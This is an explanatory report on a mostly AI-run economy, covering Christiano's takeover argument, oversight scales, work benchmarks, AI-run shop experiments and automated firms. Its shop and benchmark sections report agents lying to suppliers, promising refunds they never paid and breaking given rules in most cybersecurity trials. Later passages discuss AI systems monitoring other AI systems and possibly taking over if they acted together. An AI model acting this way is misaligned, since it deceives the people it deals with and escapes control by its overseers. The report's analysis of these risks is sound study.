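# An economy run mostly by AI systems

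## What is a largely AI-run economy?

In a largely AI-run economy, AI systems do most of the valuable work and make most of the day-to-day decisions. No such economy exists today. It would go further than familiar automation, such as a car factory where robots weld the doors but people decide which cars to build, buy the steel and set the prices. AI systems would do nearly all of that too, for firms whose suppliers and customers might often be AI systems as well. Economists study the idea because it would change who earns what, and AI safety researchers study it because people could come to depend on a lot of activity they no longer follow.

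Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made modern chatbots possible and heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center, imagined a largely AI-run economy in a talk to other researchers, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). In this economy, AI systems would design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, and design and operate robots. They would also write the large majority of all code, handle complicated lawsuits, make most trades, run most investment firms and fight any war that broke out. People would still act in these fields, but they would rely on AI systems to tell them what is happening and to advise them on strategy.

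Christiano used this world, in which nothing has yet gone wrong, as the setting for an argument about how AI systems might take power from people. He gave no date, but he offered a rough estimate that if the economic impact of AI doubles every year, it will not take very long to grow from billions of dollars to trillions. At that assumed rate, the growth would take about a decade, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024.

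In *Paul Christiano*, an October 2023 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Christiano described a gentler version. People put their savings in an index fund, AI systems run the companies in the fund, and those companies compete with little human involvement. People no longer work for money, but they still own things, and the AI systems work on their behalf. Christiano preferred this to other achievable worlds, though he did not call it the best imaginable. His reason was that people could adopt the technology without deciding, within a few years, whether to hand the future over to machines.

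Neither version requires *full automation*, in which machines can do every task needed for production at least as well and as cheaply as people. An economy could be largely AI-run well before that point, and could keep some human work after it. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that some services, such as ballet, have value partly because a person provides them. Economic choices would also remain under full automation. In *Economics in the Age of AI*, a thought experiment from June 2026, Kenta Ikeuchi imagined a society in which AI produces all goods and services and supports or even automates much of the work of parliaments, ministries and courts. Land, good locations, energy and rare metals would stay scarce there, and people would still need prices, or something like them, to decide who gets what.

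### Some vocabulary

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software, accounts or machines. A system that orders the ingredients for a recipe, pays for them and tries another shop if the first has no flour is an agent, while a chatbot that only writes out the recipe is barely one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. In its example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot then sends a request to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot that agent's user. An economy of AI agents would contain long chains of such requests, with a person at one end or perhaps at neither end.

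*Compute* is the computing capacity available for training and running AI systems, which in practice means chips, data centres and electricity. A company can use compute to train a better system or to run more copies of the one it has. For an AI-run firm, spending on compute would therefore take the place of spending on both machinery and wages.

The *labour share* is the fraction of national income paid to people for their work. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines, land and software. In a hypothetical economy with an income of 100 and a labour share of 60%, workers receive 60 and owners receive 40. If AI systems raise total income to 400 while the labour share falls to 20%, workers receive 80 and owners receive 320. Wages can therefore rise or fall when the labour share falls, depending on how much total income grows.

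*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its users or society intend. It is distinct from skill. Suppose a shop tells an AI system to raise its customer satisfaction score, and the system sends the survey only to customers who left happy. The system is competent because it raises the score, but it is poorly aligned because the shop wanted more customers to be satisfied. The intentions of users and society can also conflict, since a system can serve its owner faithfully at everyone else's expense.

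Economists also ask whether a machine is a *substitute*, which takes a worker's place, or a *complement*, which makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable. A cash machine is both. It replaces bank tellers in handing out money, but the economist James Bessen pointed out in 2016 that the number of American tellers had grown since cash machines became widespread. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and each new branch needed people for the tasks a cash machine cannot do.

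### How much machines do, and how much people watch

How much work machines do and how much attention people pay to it can change independently, but discussions of automation often treat them as one measure.

AI could take over a single task, a whole job, everything a company does or, at the extreme, most of an economy. The step from task to job is larger than it looks. Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, the lift operator, though it had changed many others. In the nineteenth century, machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose because cloth became cheaper and people bought far more of it. Eventually demand responded less to lower prices, and further automation reduced the number of jobs. This history is a good reason not to assume that the number of tasks machines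 can do equals the number of jobs that will be lost. It is a weaker guide to machines that can also do the remaining 2% of the work, and Bessen allowed that AI might have a different effect.

The other measure is *human oversight*, which is people's ability to see what a system does, understand it well enough to judge it, and stop or correct it. Under the tightest oversight, a person approves each step. As oversight loosens, people review samples of the work, then only the results, and finally nothing. Every level except the last involves some *verification*, which means checking that a piece of work does what was wanted.

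Engineers have drawn up scales like this for a long time. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for remotely operated undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues name five roles that a user can take: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a risky step, and an observer can do no more than monitor. (Whether the observer in fact reads the logs is another matter, and no scale of this kind can guarantee it.)

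Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose how much autonomy an AI agent has. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a simple one that only does sums run unattended all day. On this account, oversight need not shrink as machines improve, so a largely AI-run economy could still be supervised, although somebody would have to keep paying for the supervision.

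Three existing technologies sit at different points on the two scales.

| Technology | Work the machine does | Oversight that people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | The operator's whole job | Periodic inspection; nobody follows single trips |
| Trading algorithm | The task of placing orders, sometimes most of a trader's job | Limits, alerts and a switch that cancels everything |
| Coding agent | Many tasks within a programmer's job | Review of plans and finished code |

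Inventors had an automatic lift by 1900, but Americans took about another five decades to feel comfortable in one, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. Hardly anyone now minds that no person supervises the ride. A lift can do very few things, and engineers know exactly how it does them.

Part of Christiano's picture already exists in algorithmic trading. Trading algorithms account for more than half the cash-market volume on India's National Stock Exchange, according to Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump*. Many of these programs follow fixed rules and are not AI in today's sense, though the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, noted in February 2026 that AI now has an extended role in such trading. With or without AI, these programs trade too fast for a person to approve each order.

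The failure of Knight Capital, an American broker, shows what can happen when warnings don't lead anyone to stop an automated system. On 1 August 2012, after a botched software update, Knight's order router sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. The US regulator, the SEC (2013), found that an internal system had sent staff 97 automated emails about an error before the market opened, and that Knight did not act on them that day. Nobody had designed the emails as alarms, so the information reached people in a form that didn't prompt them to stop the router. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, but someone still has to notice in time that this is necessary.

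Coding agents are now moving along the oversight scale. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads a project's files, writes code and runs commands. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before running many commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. So they do judge the work, but mostly when they review the plan. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, swapped the command in one permission request for a plainly dangerous one. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an automated checker blocked 89% of them.

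In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated checker the default on several of its subscription plans. Engineers at Nuro, an Anthropic customer, leave research agents running overnight and review finished code in the morning. Anthropic is selling this product, and the testers worked on an artificial project where mistakes had no consequences for them, so the 13.6% probably understates the care that programmers take with their own systems. The 97% comes from real use and is harder to dismiss. Users' attention has moved from approving steps to judging plans and results, while another AI system checks the steps.

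### What would be new

Christiano thinks it would not be inherently bad if only AI systems understood certain things. Most people already live among processes they could not explain, and he includes himself. If he were shown an Amazon warehouse, he would conclude that it somehow delivers things, and he trusts that somebody made the decisions for sensible reasons. Even some systems he knows fairly well, such as a data centre, seem to him a little like living organisms, because they recover from damage in ways he cannot fully follow.

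Today, a customer who does not understand the warehouse relies on a manager who does, and the manager relies on an engineer, so the chain of trust ends with people who know the details. In the world Christiano described, no human would know them. He immediately qualified this, saying that at least most of those who make the decisions and know the details would not be human. This weaker condition is much easier to meet, because it could hold even if every field still had human experts, provided they were few and slow compared with the work.

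Christiano gave several reasons to expect this drift. AI systems would have seen far more data about their own domain than any person, and they would think quickly and exist in great numbers. Companies that want to use AI today also often need staff who understand a process well enough to fit the AI to it, but that work could be automated too. When an audience member objected to this point, Christiano conceded that people would understand AI systems better if there were fewer of them and more human labour went into each. The loss of understanding therefore depends partly on how people choose to introduce the technology.

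People who cannot judge how a decision was made will judge its results, so developers would train AI systems more and more on outcomes. People also could not monitor work they cannot follow, so AI systems would do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. Christiano expects AI systems to do most of this monitoring even in futures that go well. By October 2026, he thought large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow and that developers would have to rely on AI to measure and review AI, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

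### What is still uncertain

Whether such an economy is feasible depends on the tasks that are hard to automate. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the London School of Economics economist Luis Garicano argued that a few slow steps can hold back everything else. AI may invent any number of cancer drugs, he said, but each still needs years of clinical trials.

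Experts disagree widely about how quickly an AI-run economy could arrive. Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, gave 2040 as a median date for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to transform the economy over decades, because so much has to go right before a capable system becomes a useful one (Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*).

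It is also uncertain how concentrated ownership would be, since the same AI systems could have one owner or millions. Ikeuchi warns that even if everyone received an income, those who control the systems could become more powerful than those who only have access to them.

Control is another problem. Even in Christiano's optimistic futures, AI systems run the infrastructure and could take over if they acted together. They do not try to, and people have good reason to be confident that they will not. Finding good reason for that confidence, in an economy that no person fully understands, is the hardest of these problems.

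## How much work do AI systems already do on their own?

AI systems already do some paid work from start to finish, but how much depends heavily on the kind of work. When the result is a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, experts usually rate the best systems' work at least as highly as a professional's. Across a wider mix of freelance projects, the best system succeeds about one time in six. AI agents have also run a few very small businesses, with uneven results, and driverless taxis carry passengers in a number of cities. (AI research, where AI systems do a growing share of the work, is a separate case.)

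### Freelance projects

The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) to test AI systems on whole projects. The 240 projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, product designs, computer games and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours.

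Each project consists of a written brief, the necessary files and the professional's result. An AI agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Human judges then compare its result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Three judges vote on each project, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between judges. This figure is less reassuring than it looks because agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

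In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Nearly half of the failures that Scale Labs analysed were poor-quality work, such as childlike drawings, and more than a third were incomplete. Some agents delivered corrupt files, or a house design that changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

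The best score has since risen sixfold. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dated the jump to July 2026 and put the score at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave the same figure when judges had scored only 218 of the 240 projects. Scale Labs' leaderboard has no scores for the models released in autumn 2026, so 15.8% probably understates what the best systems can do now.

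Better models are only one reason for the rise. In the first round, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. In the new round, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI agent also acted as a demanding client, criticising each draft until it met the agent's standards or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this loop improved the results. A business could set up the same loop, so the new score is a fair measure of what is possible, but it does not measure how much the models alone improved.

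Two projects illustrate the quality of the work. In one, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for any client to accept it as finished. In the other, a client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed, which anyone who looked only at the picture could easily have missed.

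The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until its pass rate on earlier models matched that of human judges. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An AI judge can therefore help a company choose between two agents, but so far it is a poor way to decide whether a piece of work is good enough to send to a customer.

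### Professional documents

Results on OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, look very different. The test contains 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, including finance, health care and government. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. One task for a sound technician, shown in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor in the right place.

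The research organisation Epoch AI describes the scoring as a blind comparison. An expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled results, one from a model and one from a human professional, and ranks them. Companies usually quote the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

At the launch, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI has since moved to a harder internal version built from longer projects in consulting, finance and design. On that version, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, released in November 2026.

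Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has newer results on the original tasks, but it compares models only with one another, so the results don't show how they would do against human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 1,866 points, on a scale that sets a cheaper Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. By the usual formula for such ratings, Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with that model.

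A score of 84.9% also doesn't mean that 84.9% of the work is ready to use. Ties count towards it, and a narrow loss counts the same as a disastrous one. Appearance may also affect the score. In the first results, Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks, but 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). That could be because the graders liked good formatting, or because the plain-text tasks were harder.

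### Why the two tests disagree

Several of the same models have taken both tests, and the gap between their scores is enormous.

| Model | GDPval: wins or ties against an expert | Remote Labor Index: automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the GDPval score almost doubled, while the RLI score rose from four projects to six.

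Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work tested. GDPval tasks end in documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models are good at producing. Mazeika and colleagues looked beyond writing, research and software, because earlier tests concentrated on those fields much more than real freelance work does. An agent on the RLI often has to operate a 3D modelling or video program and notice when something looks wrong.

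GDPval and RLI also use different standards. A GDPval grader says which of two results is better, without knowing who made them. An RLI judge knows which result is the professional's and decides whether a client would accept the AI's, so one serious flaw can get an otherwise good project rejected. This knowledge might also make judges harsher, though the faults in the published examples are obvious even without bias.

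Larger projects also offer more chances to fail. If a project has ten parts, an agent gets each part right 85% of the time, and the failures are independent, all ten parts will be right in only about 20% of projects. Real failures are not independent, but this is one way a system can do well on single documents and badly on whole projects.

Neither score measures how much of the economy's work AI can do. GDPval is the better guide for an office that mainly produces memos and spreadsheets, while the RLI is better for a design studio.

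### Finding the information first

In both tests, the agent receives everything it needs at the start, whereas employees usually have to search old emails, ask colleagues and work out which version of a file is current.

GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, includes more of this searching. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, trading, law and finance, and gives agents up to eight hours per task. In the finance tasks, the agent works on a mock private equity deal to buy a majority stake in a snack company, and has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of the tasks across all fields, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

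That model was Claude Opus 5.5, at an average cost of $51.41 per task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 10.9% at $16.29 per task, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report on the test. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini scored above zero in finance. Models broke at least one rule they had been given in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, which should worry anyone who plans to leave such a system unattended.

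These scores call for some caution because the companies that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI developers, which gives them a commercial interest in showing where models still fall short. Safety filters also stopped some models from doing parts of the work. GPT-6 Astra would have come first without the three fields where this happened.

Scores on tests of this kind can also rise quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported in September 2026 that the new model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of work across business software, while the company's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%. Consistency is a further problem. Another test from Artificial Analysis consists of questions a business analyst might have to answer from spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of them right on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in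 ChatGPT Work* (2026). It failed at least once on each of the other 37.5%, and an employer would not know in advance which attempt would fail.

### Agents in charge of a business

Running a business differs from all these tests because the work doesn't end when the agent hands over a file. An agent that sets a bad price on Monday has less money to buy stock on Tuesday.

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius and based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs filled the fridge and played the part of the wholesaler.

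Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (2025) that the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to customers who talked it into them, and for a while told people to pay into an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. On 1 April it announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

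In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop and opened branches in New York and London. Claudius now had better records of what its stock had cost, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop then rarely had a loss-making week. Anthropic gave much of the credit to these procedures and less to a second agent, "Seymour Cash", which it had appointed as chief executive. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The agents also nearly signed a contract for future deliveries of onions before an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

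Anthropic's staff were curious and mostly friendly customers, but journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* were harder on the agent when they tested a version of the shop in their newsroom in late 2025. They persuaded it to give its goods away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red after buying, among other things, a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the same business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson gave each agent $500 and a virtual vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent ordered stock by email, set prices and tried to make money over many simulated months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while a person who played the game once finished with $844. But the model's results varied widely, and one of its runs ended below the initial $500. Agents sometimes misread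 a delivery date and never recovered. In one run, the agent closed the business and then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

Later models made more money in a harder version that lasts one simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, above the previous record of roughly $5,500, although Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. It also made different errors from earlier models. It promised a customer a refund and then did not pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and no real person lost anything. Still, an owner who saw only the balance would have thought the business was well managed.

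Andon Labs runs a café where an AI agent manages the human staff. According to Mint, the agent, which is called Mona and based on Google's Gemini, supervises stock, hiring, schedules and daily operations, while baristas make and serve the coffee. This is the reverse of how people usually picture automation, with machines doing the manual work and people managing. Mint does not report the café's takings or mistakes, so its account does not show whether the agent manages well.

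Skyfall AI, another US start-up, plans to go further by buying a small software company for up to $1 million and letting its AI system run much of it, including pricing, marketing, customer support and finance. It aims to double the company's revenue within six months, according to the Swiss news site Bluewin. Bluewin reports no purchase so far, and therefore no results, and doesn't say which decisions people would still make.

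Skyfall's main evidence is that its system did well at *RollerCoaster Tycoon*, a video game about running an amusement park. A game has fixed rules and a reliable score. The journalists' fish suggests that customers are harder to simulate. Revenue is also an odd target, because a company can raise it by selling at a loss, as Claudius did with the metal cubes.

### Robots and driverless vehicles

Machines already do a great deal of physical work without anyone guiding each movement. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024, and companies installed 542,000 that year. Amazon said in 2025 that it had more than a million robots in its warehouses. Most of these machines weld, lift or carry in places that engineers have arranged around them. Their numbers show how far automation can go under controlled conditions, but are weak evidence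 of whether robots could do a cleaner's or an electrician's job in an unfamiliar building.

Driverless taxis are the most advanced example outside such controlled places. In February 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, with nobody in the driver's seat. In China, Baidu's service had reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025. Both services carry paying passengers on public roads, so they are probably the clearest case of AI systems taking over the central task of an occupation.

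People still help self-driving cars remotely. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a human assistant, who gives guidance but does not steer. A small staff can support a large fleet this way only as long as the cars don't all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived together that the answers came late. Some cars stood still and blocked traffic.

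Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. The US company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked for about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. That is real production work, but it is one repeated task, and the total is less than a full-time employee works in a year.

### From projects to jobs and companies

A client who gives a project to an agent does not know beforehand whether the agent will succeed, so an automation rate of 15.8% should not be read as 15.8% of jobs or of freelancers' income. Suppose a project costs $200, the RLI's median price. If the agent succeeds 15.8% of the time and the client otherwise hires a freelancer at full price, trying the agent first saves $31.60 on average. The client loses money if the agent's attempt and a careful check of the result together cost more than that. Mazeika and colleagues'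 estimate of cost savings leaves out what clients would spend on failed attempts and on checking.

Clients wouldn't assign projects at random, and the calculation changes quickly if they choose well. An agent that usually succeeds at sound editing is worth using for that, even if it can't draw a floor plan. At a success rate of 80%, the same calculation leaves $160 for the attempt and the check. AI could therefore take over some kinds of freelance work almost completely while its average score across all kinds stayed low.

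The Center for AI Safety found that agents in the RLI were no less likely to succeed at projects that took people longer, so agents will not necessarily master short jobs before long ones. They can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or trying out a live computer game, which a skilled person does quickly.

Even very high scores would leave out much of what an employee does. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the RLI and GDPval to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could automate a whole profession. The RLI excludes work that needs client contact, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose success takes months to judge, though both take up much of an architect's week.

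Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, makes a broader version of this objection in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argues that people misread rising test scores as a sign that agents will soon take all jobs. The slowest step, he says, is for companies to reorganise their work around AI, which he thinks has not really begun even in software engineering, an early adopter of coding agents. By the same argument, today's tests could also underestimate AI, because they measure how well an agent fits into projects that people designed for other people. A company built around agents from the start might avoid the work agents are bad at.

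The business experiments come closest to testing such a company, but they are tiny. Claudius sold snacks from a fridge while Anthropic covered its losses and Andon Labs did the physical work. None of these agents had to deal with a lawsuit, a tax inspection, a bank demanding repayment or a competitor trying to drive it out of business. Skyfall's plan would at least involve customers who pay for a real product and can leave if it gets worse.

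## How would companies without human staff work?

In a company without human staff, AI agents would do everything that employees do now, from choosing a product to preparing the tax return. No established company works this way, though many of the pieces exist. This section follows an invented product through such a company to show which pieces are missing. The product is a sensor that sits in a plant pot and messages its owner's phone when the soil is dry.

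### One product, from idea to accounts

An agent looking for demand might read thousands of reviews of competitors' sensors and notice that buyers keep complaining about flat batteries. Today's systems do this well. They can also advertise a new sensor before it exists and count the clicks. There is much less evidence that an agent can decide which of ten plausible products the company should spend its savings on, because the results aren't known for months.

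The design consists of a circuit board, a waterproof case and an app. Coding agents can write the app, and engineers have long used software that lays out the wiring on a board. The case is harder to design, since agents in the Remote Labor Index often produced flawed 3D models. Such flaws become expensive to fix once a factory has cut a steel mould from the model.

Simulations can predict how long the battery will last, but testing also means leaving prototypes in wet soil for weeks, dropping them on a floor and measuring their radio signals in a laboratory. An agent can book the laboratory and read the results, but technicians handle the prototypes, and extra compute does not shorten the soil test.

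OpenAI is testing specialist agents for procurement, with their own credentials and access to company systems. Qazinform's *OpenAI unveils Dots as Meta's Muse reshapes AI assistant race* (2026) also lists invoice processing, email marketing, customer support and commercial contracting among the areas being tested. An agent can compare quotes and haggle by email, but it cannot easily check whether a supplier's batteries are what the supplier claims, which human buyers do by visiting factories or paying inspectors.

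The company would probably hire a contract manufacturer, as many small electronics brands do. Machines place the components and mould the cases, while people load the machines, clear jams and do much of the final assembly. A company can therefore have no employees simply because the people it needs work for someone else.

Selling is further along. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026), Meta's consumer agent, Muse, connects to Shopify for running shops, Stripe for payments and QuickBooks for bookkeeping, and users can ask it to find customers or handle logistics. Muse asks for approval before consequential steps, so a person is still needed to give it.

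In customer support, chatbots answer routine questions at any hour, but an agent that can issue refunds can issue too many, or promise one and never pay it, as agents did in the shop experiments. Someone also has to open the returned parcels.

In accounting, agents can match invoices to payments and draft the tax return. The remaining problem is that even the best models are inconsistent, and a small error in the stock records affects every later decision about what to order.

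Compute, the last item, is probably the most automated step, because a program can already rent servers from a cloud company within minutes and give them back when business is slow. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards that let agents reach a resource, pay for it and check each other's identity and record, but none for deciding who gets the resource when many agents want it. Cloud companies already partly fill this gap by using changing prices to sell spare capacity.

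### Inside the data centre

Software does most of the minute-by-minute work of running a data centre. It assigns jobs to machines, watches for faults and moves work away from hardware that fails. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but its engineers had to step in significantly only three times, according to its 2024 paper. Since 2018, Google has let an AI system directly adjust the cooling in some of its data centres, within safety limits and with operators able to take back control.

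Most of Meta's interruptions came from hardware faults, which restarting a job elsewhere does not fix. People replace chips and cables, repair pumps, maintain the backup generators and guard the site, so the building has a permanent staff, though a small one for its cost.

Construction needs far more people, and a large site can have well over a thousand electricians, pipefitters, welders and crane operators. The owner also needs permits, transformers and a connection to the power grid, which can take years. AI systems can help with drawings and schedules, but most construction work happens in half-finished surroundings, where robots are weakest. For now, the plant-sensor company could operate without staff only by renting from a company that employs people.

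### What an AI workforce could do

The best-known account of such a company's advantages is Patel's January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. It assumes AI systems that can do basically anything a person can. Patel argues that people think too much about how clever one such system would be and too little about the consequences of its being software. He was only "25% sure" that the essay roughly described how these firms would work.

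The simplest advantage of an AI-run company is that it could copy its workers. A company that needs a second excellent engineer today has to find, persuade and train one, while an AI-run company could copy its best engineer, with the same skills and judgement, or a whole team that works well together. Expensive training would also pay off more easily, because the company could spread the cost over thousands of copies. A successful company could reproduce itself in a new industry in the same way, which is very hard for human companies.

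Current prices for difficult work are much higher than the pennies Patel suggests an extra copy might cost. At Claude Opus 5.5's price and success rate on the GDPx test, each completed task cost roughly $430 in compute, not counting the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. Costs may fall quickly, but each copy still costs money to run, so a company with a fixed budget has to choose between more copies and more thought from each.

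Copies could also share what they learn. Patel imagines a central AI, "mega-Sundar", named after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai. It would send out specialised copies of itself and absorb what they saw in every customer conversation and engineering decision. Human organisations lose much of this knowledge because managers get filtered reports and new staff take years to train.

Agents today mostly pass on lessons in a cruder way, through written notes, stored memories or the training of a new model. A wrong lesson would spread as easily as a right one, and removing it can be awkward. Users of Dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents, cannot delete a single memory and have to delete the whole agent instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. A company would want a way to remove one copy's wrong conclusion about a supplier without deleting all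 its agents.

Pichai cannot personally oversee some 200,000 employees, but Patel claims that copies of an AI Pichai could review every code change, shape every product and answer every customer. Every decision would then follow from one coherent view, with no employees pursuing their own goals.

The cost of compute limits this. Suppose the plant-sensor company grows and gets 10,000 customer messages a day. At two cents of compute each, answering them costs $200 a day. If each message got as much compute as that model's average GDPx attempt, $51.41, the daily bill would be about $514,000. Patel proposes spending enormous sums on the few decisions that matter most, perhaps $100 billion a year on a chief executive for Google, and leaving the rest to smaller, specialised copies. That is sensible, but most customers would then deal with a cheaper copy that only approximates the manager's judgement.

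Copies of an AI agent can also share a fault. If 1,000 human buyers each have a 2% chance of missing a defective battery, and their mistakes are independent, about 20 of them will approve it. If 1,000 copies of one agent have the same 2% chance but always fail together, usually none approves the battery, but one time in 50 all of them do. Both groups average 20 bad orders, but a company can survive 20 bad orders much more easily than 1,000.

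Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, extend this worry to the whole economy, because different firms may use the same agent. They cite as a precedent the "flash crash" of 2010, when US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. A firm could reduce the danger by paying extra for a different developer's model to check the work, although models from different developers can share a weakness.

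### The edge of the firm

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Koh, an economist at MIT, wrote their chapter as a list of open questions for economists. One is why a single firm doesn't do everything. The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic answer in 1937, which is that a firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs more than buying it from outside. People communicate slowly and often dislike work, so a large firm spends heavily on meetings, managers and incentives.

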